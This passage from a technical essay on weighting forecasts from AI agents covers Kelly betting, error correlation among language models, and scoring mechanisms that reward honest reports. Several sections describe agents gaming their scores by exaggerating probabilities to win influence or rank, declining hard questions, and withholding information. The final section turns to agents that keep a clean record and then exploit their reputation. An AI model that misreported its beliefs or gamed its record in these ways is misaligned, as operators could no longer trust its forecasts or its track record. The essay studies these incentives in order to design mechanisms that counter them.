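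Even 20 results a day are too few to tell good forecasters apart. The earlier pair that reported 0.75 and 0.74 would need more than two years, and by then both models would probably have been replaced. The proofs that the most accurate agent ends up with all the weight are therefore a poor guide to such systems. Bouchaud and Farmer's model, in which newcomers constantly arrive, is closer, but AI agents share underlying AI models and so share more of their mistakes.

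An operator can lengthen the record by carrying an old model's credit over to its replacement, but part of that record then comes from a model that no longer runs. It is more useful to pool results from agents that use the same model and staking rule, as long as they don't all bet on the same events.

Agents come and go even faster than models. In the derivatives-trading fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, users created at least 500 agents in about ten weeks, but only 91 to 117 were active at once. If users mostly abandon agents that lose money, the remaining records look better than they should. The luckiest of 100 equally good agents is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and the luckiest of 500 is about 3. An operator that compares the best active agent only with other active agents will therefore mistake some of that agent's luck for skill.

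## Why the most accurate agent may not give the best combined forecast

A weighting scheme designed to find the best agent may not produce the best combined forecast. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, and one agent always forecasts 0.3 while another always forecasts 0.8. The second agent is more accurate, with a relative entropy of 0.105 against 0.192 for the first. But an average that gives 40 per cent of the weight to the first agent and 60 per cent to the second equals the true probability.

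Under the multiplying rule, the better agent ends up with all the weight and the combined forecast settles at 0.8. The ln n bound still holds, because it limits the combined forecast's loss only relative to single agents. Compared with the 40–60 average, the system loses about 0.105 nats a round, or more than 1,000 nats over 10,000 rounds.

### Smaller bets keep both agents

Kets and colleagues simulated a betting market with these same numbers, in which both traders staked a fraction c of the Kelly bet. They ran each market for 100,000 rounds, averaged the price and the traders' wealth over the last 10,000, and repeated this 1,000 times. At c = 1, the second trader ended up with all the wealth and the price settled at 0.8, which matches the proof for full Kelly bettors. At c = 0.01, both traders survived and the price averaged about 0.6.

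The first trader loses at c = 1 because it bets too much. When the second trader owns nearly everything, the price is close to 0.8, which is too high, so the first trader is right to bet against the event. But a full Kelly bet for its belief of 0.3 is 62.5 per cent of its wealth, which multiplies its wealth by 3.5 with probability 0.4 and by 0.375 with probability 0.6. Its expected wealth rises by 62.5 per cent a round, but its growth rate is −0.087, so its wealth shrinks towards zero in the long run despite the favourable bet, as the over-bettor's does.

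At c = 0.2, the same trader stakes 12.5 per cent of its wealth and has a growth rate of +0.082, so it recovers whenever the other trader gets far ahead. The calculated growth rate is positive for any c below about 0.85.

Kets and colleagues prove less than their simulations suggest. One theorem covers many betting rules, including full and fractional Kelly. A trader who stakes a share b of its wealth on the event at price m, when the true probability is q, multiplies its wealth on average by

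1 − b(m − q)/m.

It therefore loses on average when the price is too high and gains when the price is too low. If two traders both hold some wealth and neither expects to gain or lose, the price must equal q. The paper calls this only weak evidence about long-run prices, because real traders' wealth keeps changing.

Another of their theorems shows that small bets don't help if both beliefs are too high or both are too low, because the trader closer to the truth ends up with all the wealth however little the two stake. They conjectured that the average price approaches the truth as c shrinks to zero, and supported this with simulations. In the example, the conjecture implies that the first trader's average share of wealth approaches (0.8 − 0.6)/(0.8 − 0.3), or 40 per cent.

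### Half-trusting the price

Staking a fraction of the Kelly bet is equivalent to partly trusting the price. For an agent with belief p, Beygelzimer and colleagues rewrite the smaller stake as

c(p − m)/(1 − m) = (p′ − m)/(1 − m), where p′ = cp + (1 − c)m.

The right-hand side is the full Kelly bet for belief p′, which is a mixture of the agent's own belief and the price. If an agent's belief is 0.8, the price is 0.6 and c = ½, the agent stakes 25 per cent of its wealth, just as a full Kelly bettor with a belief of 0.7 would.

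This can be sensible even for an agent that doesn't mind risk. If its belief rests on 20 past patches and it thinks the price reflects 80 others, then by Bayes' rule it should give its own belief a weight of 20/(20 + 80), so c = 0.2.

When all agents use the same c, the price is still the wealth-weighted average of their original beliefs. When their values of c differ, each agent's influence is proportional to its wealth multiplied by its c, so if two agents have the same wealth, the more confident one moves the price further.

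Partial trust also makes the price less stable. In a simulation of 100 agents with c = 0.2, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that the price followed recent results, with each round counting about 4 per cent less than the next. With full Kelly bets, the price followed the frequency over all rounds.

### How close the average price gets

*Far from the Madding Crowd* (Bottazzi and Giachini, 2016) shows that the price never settles while both traders survive. In the example, the price would keep returning arbitrarily close to both 0.3 and 0.8, though perhaps rarely.

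They also repeated the simulation at c = 0.01, with a million runs for each true probability they tried. For many of these probabilities, the average price differed from the truth by a small but statistically significant amount, leaning towards the belief of the trader with the lower relative entropy. They argue that Kets and colleagues missed this difference because their confidence intervals were too wide. But they also confirmed the conjecture using an approximation that treats wealth as changing continuously, in which the difference disappears as c approaches zero.

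The gap matters more at larger Kelly fractions. In the example, the two traders have equal growth rates at a price of about 0.615 with quarter Kelly bets and about 0.64 with half Kelly bets. The price tends to move back towards those values instead of 0.6.

The average price can even be further from the true probability than one trader's belief is. Bottazzi and Giachini give an example with a true probability of 0.2, beliefs of 0.1 and 0.32, and c = 0.96. The average price is 0.319, which is off by 0.119, while the first trader's belief is off by 0.1. Measured by relative entropy, though, the average price is slightly more accurate than either belief, at 0.0355 against 0.0444 and 0.0360. They prove that the average price has lower relative entropy than either belief for any two fractional Kelly bettors with the same c who both survive.

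Bottazzi and Giachini consider a very small c unrealistic, since c = 0.01 corresponds to a risk aversion γ between 75 and 120, far above what experiments find in people. This objection is weaker for AI agents, because an operator that collects probabilities and updates the weights itself can set c to any value.

But agents that see the combined forecast can undo the benefit. In another of Bottazzi and Giachini's examples, one trader replaces its belief each round with the last price, while the other never changes its belief. The price then moves steadily to the second trader's belief, even if the first trader started with an exactly correct belief. A fractional Kelly bettor avoids this because it mixes the price with a fixed belief of its own.

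### When opposite errors cancel

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* (Dindo and Massari, 2020) extends the result to the complete markets described earlier, where agents also decide how much to save. Each agent's belief is a mixture of the market's consensus and the agent's own fixed opinion. If the best weighted average of all the opinions is the same as the best single opinion, the consensus cannot beat the best agent.

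For a yes-or-no event, a weighted average can beat every agent only if some forecasts are too high and others too low. If three agents say 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the true probability is 0.6, the best average gives all the weight to the first. If one agent knows the true probability, no average can improve on that agent's forecast.

For the consensus to be more accurate than the best agent, the agents must err in opposite directions and at least one must give some weight to the consensus. Without that weight, the market selects the best agent and discards the others. In Dindo and Massari's example, the true probability is 0.5 and the two agents' opinions are 0.4 and 0.7, so the best average gives two thirds of the weight to the first. Suppose each agent gives 20 per cent of the weight to its own opinion and the rest to the consensus. If the first agent came to dominate, the consensus would be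 0.4 and the second agent would believe 0.46. The second would then be more accurate and start to gain on the first. Both therefore survive, and the consensus is more accurate than either opinion.

They prove that the consensus approaches the truth as these agents rely less and less on their own opinions, provided some weighted average of the opinions equals the truth. Agents that all have the same bias can't produce this result, however little they rely on their own opinions.

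### Are language models' errors on opposite sides?

These models repeat one event with a fixed probability, whereas AI agents usually face a different question each time. The benefit of combining two agents' forecasts then depends on how often they err in opposite directions on the same question. If their errors are normally distributed around zero, this happens on half of all questions when the errors are independent, but on only a quarter when their correlation is 0.7.

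Correlation also limits how much an average can gain from extra agents. Suppose N agents have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error has N terms of σ² and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by N²:

σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ]/N.

Independent agents would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore worth

N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

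independent agents. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) credits this formula to a 1965 work by Kish on survey sampling.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the correlation between agents' errors in a market of ten agents that all ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Each started with $100 and kept its winnings over 50 questions, so successful agents gained influence on the price. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, so the ten agents were equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of agents with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.70, also about 1.4.

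The market was right on 67.6 per cent of questions, and a single agent on 70.2 per cent. The difference is within the margin of error, but using ten agents clearly didn't improve accuracy much. Accuracy also stayed about the same in tests with between 5 and 40 agents.

They traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training step that makes a model favour the kinds of answers raters preferred. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, this step raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, but it also raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75, which made additional copies of the agent less useful.

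Making agents disagree isn't enough if it also makes them less accurate. When Begin and colleagues greatly increased the randomness of the model's answers, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62 per cent. Assigning roles such as sceptic or domain expert worked better, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Using different models lowered it to 0.40, at which ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

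The models in these tests were fairly small and old, and the questions came from a benchmark about common misconceptions, which probably increased the correlation. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of different models. It estimates that three such models are worth about 1.3 independent ones, although the formula above gives 1.2. Part of this correlation may come from the outcomes, since two perfect forecasters who both say 0.6 will both be off by 0.4 if the event happens.

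### When a worse agent deserves weight

Suppose two agents have errors that average zero, with standard deviations s₁ for the better agent and s₂ for the worse one. The average with the lowest squared error gives the worse agent positive weight only if

ρ < s₁/s₂.

If two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.77, the less accurate agent should get no weight when its typical error is more than 1.3 times the other's. If their typical errors are 0.20 and 0.22, the best weighted average has a typical error of about 0.195 at that correlation and 0.175 at a correlation of 0.4.

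*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an example where giving all the weight to the best model would have been more accurate than giving every model a vote. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

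Diversity can still help when the models are closer in quality. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested teams of models on 113 questions from a forecasting tournament and found that a team's strength came from combining accurate forecasters with weakly correlated errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that choosing the most accurate models is optimal when errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a team with lower average accuracy can be better.

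### Copies in a weighted average

Copies of one model can dominate an average, whether an operator runs them for convenience or one party creates them to gain more influence over the result. Suppose a group contains nine copies of the agent that forecasts 0.3 and one agent that forecasts 0.8, and all ten start with equal weight. The combined forecast is 0.35, although the true value is 0.6.

An equal vote stays at 0.35 forever. Under the multiplying rule, the copies behave like one agent with nine times the starting weight, and the other agent matches their combined weight after about 25 rounds on average. The limit on the system's extra loss relative to that agent rises from ln 2 to ln 10, a one-time increase of 1.6 nats. If the weights move as if every agent staked one hundredth of the Kelly bet, catching up takes roughly 800 rounds.

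Real copies of a model don't give identical answers, so extra copies add a little information. The table assumes that all agents' errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.70 between copies of one model and 0.40 between different models.

| Ten agents | Equivalent number of independent agents |
|---|---|
| Ten copies of one model | 1.4 |
| Eight copies and two other models, equal weight per agent | 1.6 |
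| Eight copies and two other models, equal weight per model | 1.8 |
| Ten different models | 2.2 |

### Caps, floors and slower updating

An operator can stop one agent from dominating the combined forecast by capping its weight. With two agents, a 70 per cent cap on one guarantees the other at least 30 per cent. The next table gives the long-run relative entropy of the combined forecast in two cases where the agents forecast 0.3 and 0.8. In the first case, the truth lies between the two forecasts. In the second case, one agent's forecast is exactly right.

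| Rule | Truth is 0.6 | Truth is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying rule, no cap | 0.105 | 0 |
| 90 per cent cap | 0.054 | 0.007 |
| 70 per cent cap | 0.005 | 0.054 |
| Equal weights | 0.005 | 0.138 |
| Very small fraction of the Kelly bet | close to 0 | 0 |

Capping the most accurate agent's weight improves the combined forecast only if the other agents correct more error than they add. Otherwise, the cap lowers the forecast's expected accuracy in every round.

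Floors are more useful when agents change. In the earlier example of agents that forecast 0.8 and 0.6, suppose they swap models after 1,000 rounds. Without a floor, the weights typically need another 1,000 rounds to become equal. With a 5 per cent floor, they need about 70. But if each agent has its own floor, ten copies of a bad model would keep half the weight forever. A cap on each agent doesn't stop copies from gaining a large combined weight either. Both limits work better when they apply to the combined weight of all the agents that share a model.

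The last row of the table looks best because it allows the weights to find the right average, but they take a long time to do so. Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, study a rule that multiplies each weight by

1 − η + η × (agent's probability/combined probability),

where both probabilities are for the actual outcome. This is the same update as in a market where everyone stakes a fraction η of the Kelly bet.

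For two agents and 10,000 rounds, the paper's recommended η is about 0.006. With that η, the system's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed average by at most about 236 nats, whatever the outcomes. In the example with beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, the ordinary multiplying rule would lose over 1,000 nats more than the best fixed average. But the ordinary rule has a tighter limit on how far its loss can exceed that of the best single agent. Its limit is 0.7 nats, compared with ln 2/η, or about 118 nats, for the paper's system.

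Lowering Hedge's learning rate does not have the same benefit. With logarithmic loss, it only delays the point at which the best agent has nearly all the weight, and an agent still loses all its weight if it gives zero probability to something that happens. Under Soft-Bayes, that agent keeps at least 1 − η of its weight. This protects a useful agent from a single mistake, but it also means that an agent loses less than 1 per cent of its influence after a disastrous mistake.

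An operator can measure what an agent adds by removing it, choosing the best weights for the rest, and comparing the combined forecasts with and without it. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* uses this method to judge how replaceable each model is. In the opening example, removing the less accurate agent raises the relative entropy of the best average from 0 to 0.105. Any one of nine identical copies adds nothing by this test, however good its record is.

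## How agents report when influence is the prize

The methods described so far treat each agent's report as its actual belief. But an agent that wants a high weight may gain by reporting something it doesn't believe. Usually this means exaggerating, which is another way to take a risk.

### Exaggeration as a bet

Suppose a system works like the betting market and multiplies each agent's weight by its reported probability for the actual outcome, divided by the price. The price is 0.5, and an agent with a small weight believes the event has probability 0.6. If the agent reports r, the multiplier is 2r when the event happens and 2(1 − r) when it doesn't. The expected multiplier is

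0.6 × 2r + 0.4 × 2(1 − r) = 0.8 + 0.4r.

An honest report of 0.6 gives an expected weight of 1.04, and a report of 1 gives 1.2. The agent that reports certainty therefore has the highest expected weight, although it has a 40 per cent chance of losing all its weight for good. This is equivalent to staking everything on an even-money bet. Agents with other risk attitudes report the beliefs that their bets would imply, which are 0.69 for γ = ½ and 0.55 for γ = 2, as in the earlier betting example. Only an agent that values the logarithm of its weight reports 0.6.

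This is true even though the logarithmic score is proper. A proper score makes honesty best for agents that want the highest expected score, but under the multiplying rule, an agent's weight depends on the exponential of its total score. More variation in the total score therefore raises the agent's expected weight, even if its expected score stays the same.

A lower learning rate weakens the incentive. If the system raises each multiplier to the power η and everyone else reports 0.5, an agent that maximises its expected weight chooses the report that satisfies

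r/(1 − r) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/(1 − η)).

The agent reports 0.69 when η = ½ and 0.61 when η = 0.1. A system that updates slowly can therefore get nearly honest reports even from agents that don't mind risk.

### Self-interested experts

Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, study experts who want to maximize their expected weight. Their motivating example is FiveThirtyEight, whose public ratings could affect how much business a pollster gets. They consider a rule that multiplies each weight by 1 − η × loss. Under this rule, the expected multiplier depends only on the expected loss, so experts report honestly if the loss is squared error.

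When experts are scored by absolute error, each reports 0 or 1, whichever is closer to its belief. Suppose one expert believes 0.49 and another believes 1. Their average belief is 0.745, so together they expect the event to happen. But the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the system has to break a tie. At the time, FiveThirtyEight's ratings relied mainly on absolute error.

An operator judged by absolute error can still use a proper rule to set the weights, but its loss guarantee is weaker. With honest experts, a system that always makes a definite prediction can keep its long-run loss to about twice the best expert's. Roughgarden and Schrijvers find a rule that keeps self-interested experts honest and limits the loss to 2 + √2, or about 3.4, times the best expert's. Under the standard rule, the loss can be at least four times the best expert's. If the system can randomise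 its predictions, their limit is 2.62 times, whereas with honest experts the loss could be close to the best expert's. They also prove that, under mild conditions, no method makes the average regret vanish when self-interested experts face absolute error.

Rescaling the weights creates another incentive to misreport, even with squared error. In an example from *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), two agents share the weight in proportion to their scores, which are 1 minus squared error. One believes the probability is 0.5 and knows that its rival will report 1. If the event doesn't happen, the rival scores zero and the first agent gets all the weight, so its report only affects its share if the event happens. Honestly reporting 0.5 gives it an average share of 0.71, while reporting 0.8 gives it 0.74.

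Freeman and colleagues avoid this problem by treating weights as wagers. Each agent's new weight is its old weight multiplied by

1 − η × (its loss − the weighted average loss).

The agents' gains and losses in weight cancel, so the system doesn't need to rescale the weights. If the loss function is proper, an agent that cares only about its expected weight in the next round does best by reporting honestly. The combined forecast also has vanishing regret, and on FiveThirtyEight's data it performed about as well as standard methods that don't guarantee honesty. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) explains that, within a broad class of updating rules, only those equivalent to wagers whose gains and losses cancel in this way guarantee honest reports.

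Some systems choose a panel of agents each round instead of averaging every agent's report. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) shows that the same update keeps agents honest if the system treats each possible panel as a single expert. This quickly becomes hard to manage, since 20 agents can form 1,140 panels of three.

### Prizes for first place

Leaderboards and systems that send each job to the top-ranked agent give agents a stronger reason to exaggerate. Suppose four agents all believe an event has probability 0.7, and the agent with the best Brier score wins a prize. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 25 per cent chance of winning. If one reports 1 instead, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.30, but its chance of winning rises to 70 per cent because it wins whenever the event happens.

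A report of 0.71 would be just as good while the others stay at 0.7. But then another agent could report 0.72, and so on towards 1.

Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, model forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. Such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards zero or one, so well-calibrated forecasters can look overconfident. Lichtendahl and Winkler add that a decision maker who understands this incentive can correct for it. The correction is harder with AI agents if the operator doesn't know which of them are competing for rank and which are overconfident.

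Ranking can also make it impossible for the best forecaster to win. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has probability 0.5. Alice correctly reports 0.5, Bob reports 0.9 and Charlie reports 0.1. Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. To have a chance, Alice would have to report a more extreme probability than theirs, such as 0 or 1.

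Some people do tailor their forecasts to win competitions. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to forecast American college basketball, run by the data science platform Kaggle. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Among language models, exaggeration can spread without any agent intending it if an operator keeps only the agents that rank first.

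Besides exaggerating, forecasters can improve their rank by choosing which questions to answer. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that forecasters ranked by average Brier score should avoid hard questions. Someone who knows that an event has probability q still expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), so a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10 and 90 per cent, even if they know that probability exactly. An AI agent that can decline jobs has the same incentive to decline uncertain ones.

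Competition also discourages forecasters from sharing what they know. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, nine of the top ten forecasters had commented on at most 21 per cent of the questions they answered. Sempere and Lawsen don't say how often other users comment, but they quote a top-ten forecaster who commented less after realising that sharing helped competitors. This could be a serious problem for multi-agent debate, which depends on agents explaining their answers to each other.

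### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can make honesty strictly best if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. With one event and fixed rival reports, an agent's report can have four results. The agent wins whatever happens, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result. An agent whose true belief matches one of those reports has no reason to prefer it to another with the same result.

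They therefore choose the winner by lottery. With n agents, each agent's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (its score − the average score of the others),

where the score is again 1 minus squared error. The chances always sum to one. An agent can't change the other agents' scores, so it maximises its chance by maximising its own expected score, which requires honesty. In the example with four agents who believe 0.7, reporting 1 would reduce an agent's chance from 25 to 22.75 per cent. The comparison with the others' average comes from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who used it to set payments.

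The lottery also makes risk attitude irrelevant. An agent either wins the prize or doesn't, and both cautious and bold agents prefer a higher chance of winning.

But a single lottery is a poor way to find the best forecaster. For competitions with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough events, the most accurate forecaster almost certainly wins.

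The number of events needed to identify the best forecaster can be very large. Suppose one forecaster out of 100 is always certain and right, and the other 99 are always certain and wrong. In each event's lottery, the perfect forecaster wins with probability 2 per cent, and each of the others wins with probability just under 1 per cent. After 100 events, the perfect forecaster has two wins on average, but there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one of the others has four or more.

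Frongillo and colleagues calculate how many events are enough to guarantee a 95 per cent chance that the winner's average squared error is within 0.1 of the best. For 100 forecasters, the original proof shows that about 18 million events are enough, and their tighter proof lowers this to about 440,000. If everyone were honest, choosing the forecaster with the best total score would take about 1,500. These are worst-case guarantees, so a typical competition would need fewer events, but the lottery clearly adds a lot of noise.

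Frongillo and colleagues propose accepting slightly dishonest reports to reduce the noise. One version chooses the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(η × total score), the same as Hedge's weights. With a suitably low η, any report far from an agent's true belief is always worse for the agent than some other report, and the number of events needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. They also prove that regret vanishes for agents that plan several rounds ahead. Their guarantee compares the system with the best agent's true beliefs, whereas the ln n bound compared it only with reports.

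All this assumes independent events. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) notes that the lotteries no longer guarantee honesty when events are correlated, as with patches that share a library, and it extends the Hedge-style approach to that case.

### Hedging in large competitions

A long competition does not guarantee that agents will be honest without a lottery, even though choosing the top scorer works with so few events when everyone is honest. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) call the belief that it does folklore and give a counterexample in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*.

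In one case of their example, each event has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9. One forecaster knows which, while the others have no information and believe the probability is 0.5. If there are at least 32 events and the others report roughly honestly, the informed forecaster does better by reporting 0.3 and 0.7 than by reporting anything close to 0.1 and 0.9. The forecasters can't all be nearly honest in equilibrium, however many events there are.

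A short calculation shows why. Suppose a forecaster gives the likelier outcome of every event probability r, while its rivals always report 0.5. Comparing total squared errors, the forecaster wins if the likelier outcome happens in more than

(r + ½)/2

of the events. An honest forecaster who reports 0.9 needs it to happen more than 70 per cent of the time, but one who reports 0.7 needs only 60 per cent. The more moderate report is less accurate, but it wins in every case where the honest report would win, and in some others.

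In this example the gain from misreporting is tiny, because an honest forecaster would already win more than 99.9 per cent of the time, but it is larger when the forecaster's lead is smaller. If the likelier outcome has probability 0.7 and there are 50 events, an honest forecaster wins outright about 92 per cent of the time, while one who reports 0.55 wins about 99 per cent of the time. The operator would probably pick the right forecaster but get a much less useful forecast.

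A forecaster far ahead of the rest plays safe, while one who is behind may exaggerate to have a chance of catching up. Monroe and colleagues compare this to basketball teams, which attempt more three-point shots when they are losing near the end. They also find that two forecasters stay approximately honest if both think they have a realistic chance of winning and are uncertain enough about each other's reports and the outcomes. They expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two strong forecasters, because each has to beat the luckiest of the others. They suggest that competitions should reveal less on their leaderboards, so that contestants don't know whether they are ahead.

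### Scoring agents against their peers

Another approach is to reduce the noise in the outcomes. If an event with probability 0.05 happens, an excellent forecaster who reported 0.06 gets a squared error of 0.88. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, attribute misreporting and weak forecasters' lucky wins to such noise. They prove that if a competition could score reports against the true probability, honest reporting would be an equilibrium under fairly general conditions on forecasters' beliefs. They also prove that a less noisy estimate of that probability gives the best forecaster a higher chance of winning.

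WOMAC estimates the truth from the other forecasters' reports. To score an agent on an event, it finds the peers who did best against actual outcomes, averages their forecasts for that event, and measures the squared distance between the agent's report and this average. In the four-agent example, the peers' average is 0.7, so an agent that reports 1 comes last whether or not the event happens.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on two human forecasting competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions, the other with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions to score the forecasters and held back 10 others. WOMAC scores predicted forecasters' accuracy on the held-back questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. Averaging roughly the top 5 per cent of peers worked best.

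The WOMAC paper doesn't prove that WOMAC itself makes forecasters honest, and old data can't show how people would have responded to it. Its theorems also assume that forecasters' errors are independent once the truth is fixed, but different language models often make the same mistakes. Suppose the best agents all report 0.05 when the true probability is 0.6. Measured against their reports, an agent that correctly reports 0.6 gets a squared error of about 0.30, while the agents that are wrong get almost none. WOMAC checks peers against outcomes across many events, which helps remove bad forecasters but doesn't protect an agent that is alone in spotting an unusual danger.

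### Letting agents choose their own weights

An agent may have information about its own strengths that its record doesn't show. For example, a medical model might be able to identify the relevant study as one it has read. Wagering mechanisms use this information by letting each agent choose a wager along with its forecast, then weighting the forecasts by the wagers.

In the weighted-score wagering mechanism, which Freeman and colleagues build on, an agent gains when it beats the wager-weighted average score, which includes its own. If the agent wagers w and the others wager W in total, its net payout is

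wW/(w + W) × (its score − the others' average score).

An agent's expected gain is its expected advantage over the others multiplied by a factor that always rises with its wager. An agent that expects to beat the others and doesn't mind risk therefore wagers as much as it can, and one that expects to do worse wagers nothing. Suppose the others wager 1 in total and the agent expects an advantage of 0.1. It expects to gain 0.05 if it wagers 1, and 0.09 if it wagers 9. An agent with an expected advantage of 0.01 would also wager the maximum, so the wagers don't show which agent knows more.

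Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, change the payout so that wagers carry this information. Their mechanism, WALLA, pays an agent

w × (s − b − cw),

where s is the agent's score, b is a baseline that depends only on the other agents, and c is a constant that sets a charge on large wagers.

The agent's report affects only the score s, and the payout multiplies s by a wager that the agent has already fixed. The agent therefore maximises its expected payout by maximising its expected score, which it does by reporting its true belief if the score is proper. This holds even if seeing the others' reports would change the agent's belief, whereas the older mechanism can fail to guarantee honesty in that case.

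To find the best wager, let A be the agent's expected advantage over the baseline, s − b. Its expected payout is wA − cw², which is highest at

w = A/(2c).

An agent with twice the expected advantage therefore makes twice the wager, and one that expects to do worse than the baseline wagers nothing.

Using the average of the other agents' scores as the baseline has a drawback, because it lets an agent make a risk-free profit. Suppose two others make equal wagers and report 0.3 and 0.8. An agent that knows nothing about the event but sees their reports could report 0.55. Its score would beat their average score by 0.0625 whether or not the event happened, so a small wager is certain to make money. Sempere and Lawsen describe a similar incentive on forecasting platforms that add up scores relative to the crowd, where copying the average forecast is never worse than skipping a question.

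WALLA's other version prevents this by using the score of the other agents' average forecast as the baseline, but an agent can then gain when another agent's forecast improves. Both versions may pay out more than they collect, although with the experiments' settings the operator can lose at most 0.5 per question, however many agents take part.

### WALLA with language models

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four fairly small and old models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small network for each one to set the model's wager based on its internal state.

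In one test, several copies of a medical model answered questions about biomedical research, but only one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. The model's accuracy was 87.6 per cent with the abstract and 63.1 without it. With eight copies, an equal-weight average was right 67.2 per cent of the time, and WALLA 87.1 per cent. The copies without the abstract had learned to wager close to zero.

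Another test used questions where the evidence made an informed forecast less extreme, and gave that evidence to one of four copies. The uninformed copies were the most confident, so weighting each copy by its confidence gave a relative entropy of 0.61, worse than the 0.26 from equal weights and the 0.02 from WALLA. Weighting agents by confidence makes this mistake even when they are honest, and it also gives them a reason to exaggerate.

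When the four different models answered without extra information, WALLA helped less.

| Question set | Best single model | Equal weights | WALLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 79.8% | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | 87.2% | 85.2% | 86.8% |
| School science | 90.4% | 87.4% | 89.9% |

The table shows the version of WALLA with the average-score baseline. It did better than equal weights on all three sets but beat the best single model only on medical exams. A central system that could read all the models' internal states did slightly better than WALLA on all three.

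These experiments test the wagers but not the honesty guarantee, because the models had no chance to learn to misreport. The wagers also weren't fully rational. On the general knowledge questions, all four models lost on average and would have done better by wagering nothing, though for two of them the loss was within the margin of error.

The training method may explain this. After each question, the network learned from the wager that would have been best in hindsight, which is never negative. Suppose an agent's advantage is +0.3 on half of all questions and −0.3 on the other half, and it can't tell which to expect. Its expected advantage is zero, so it should wager nothing. But with c = 0.5, the hindsight wagers are 0.3 and 0, and a network trained on them learns to wager 0.15. If the advantages were +0.1 and −0.1 instead, it would learn to wager only 0.05. Neither agent is better than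 the baseline on average, but the one with more variable scores gets three times the weight.

Luo and colleagues say their method encourages models to keep participating because it pushes wagers towards zero less strongly than training directly on payouts would.

### How risk attitude changes the wager

WALLA's theory assumes that agents are risk-neutral, so they care only about their expected payout. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what happens without that assumption. Let v be the variance of an agent's advantage, and let λ measure how much the agent dislikes variance. A negative λ means that it enjoys risk. The agent chooses w to maximise

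wA − cw² − (λ/2)vw²,

and its best wager is

w = A/(2c + λv).

The table compares three agents that have the same information and the same expected advantage, with A = 0.1, c = 0.5 and v = 0.25.

| Agent | λ | Wager | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 0.067 | 18% |
| Risk-neutral | 0 | 0.100 | 27% |
| Risk-loving | −2 | 0.200 | 55% |

The risk-loving agent gets three times the cautious agent's weight, although it knows no more than the cautious agent does. If λ were −4 or lower, the agent would wager as much as the system allowed.

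An agent's attitude to risk also affects what it reports. Suppose an agent believes an event has a 0.7 probability and wagers 0.2, and the baseline is the same whether or not the event happens. By the same kind of calculation, the agent reports 0.74 if λ is −2 and 0.67 if λ is 2.

If the operator raised the charge on wagers to c = 5, the three agents would wager about 0.0095, 0.0100 and 0.0105, so they would have almost equal weights. But the risk-neutral agent's expected profit would fall by 90 per cent, and what remained might be too little to make finding good information worthwhile. If the operator multiplied all payouts by ten to restore the profit, the risk would grow too, and the risk-loving agent would again have three times the cautious agent's weight.

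A lottery would work better. If each payout changed an agent's chance of winning one fixed prize, as in the competitions Witkowski and colleagues designed, all three agents would wager 0.1 and report honestly. Luck would decide who gets the prize but wouldn't affect the combined forecast, because the weights come from the wagers, not past winnings.

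## How untrustworthy agents build good records

A scoring rule that makes honest forecasts the best choice has no effect on how an agent does the rest of its work, and the agent can harm clients and still keep a good record. Some agents act in ways that cause damage so rarely that none has happened yet. Others behave well until they have a reputation worth exploiting, and some kinds of misconduct raise an agent's score.

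### Copying a skilled record

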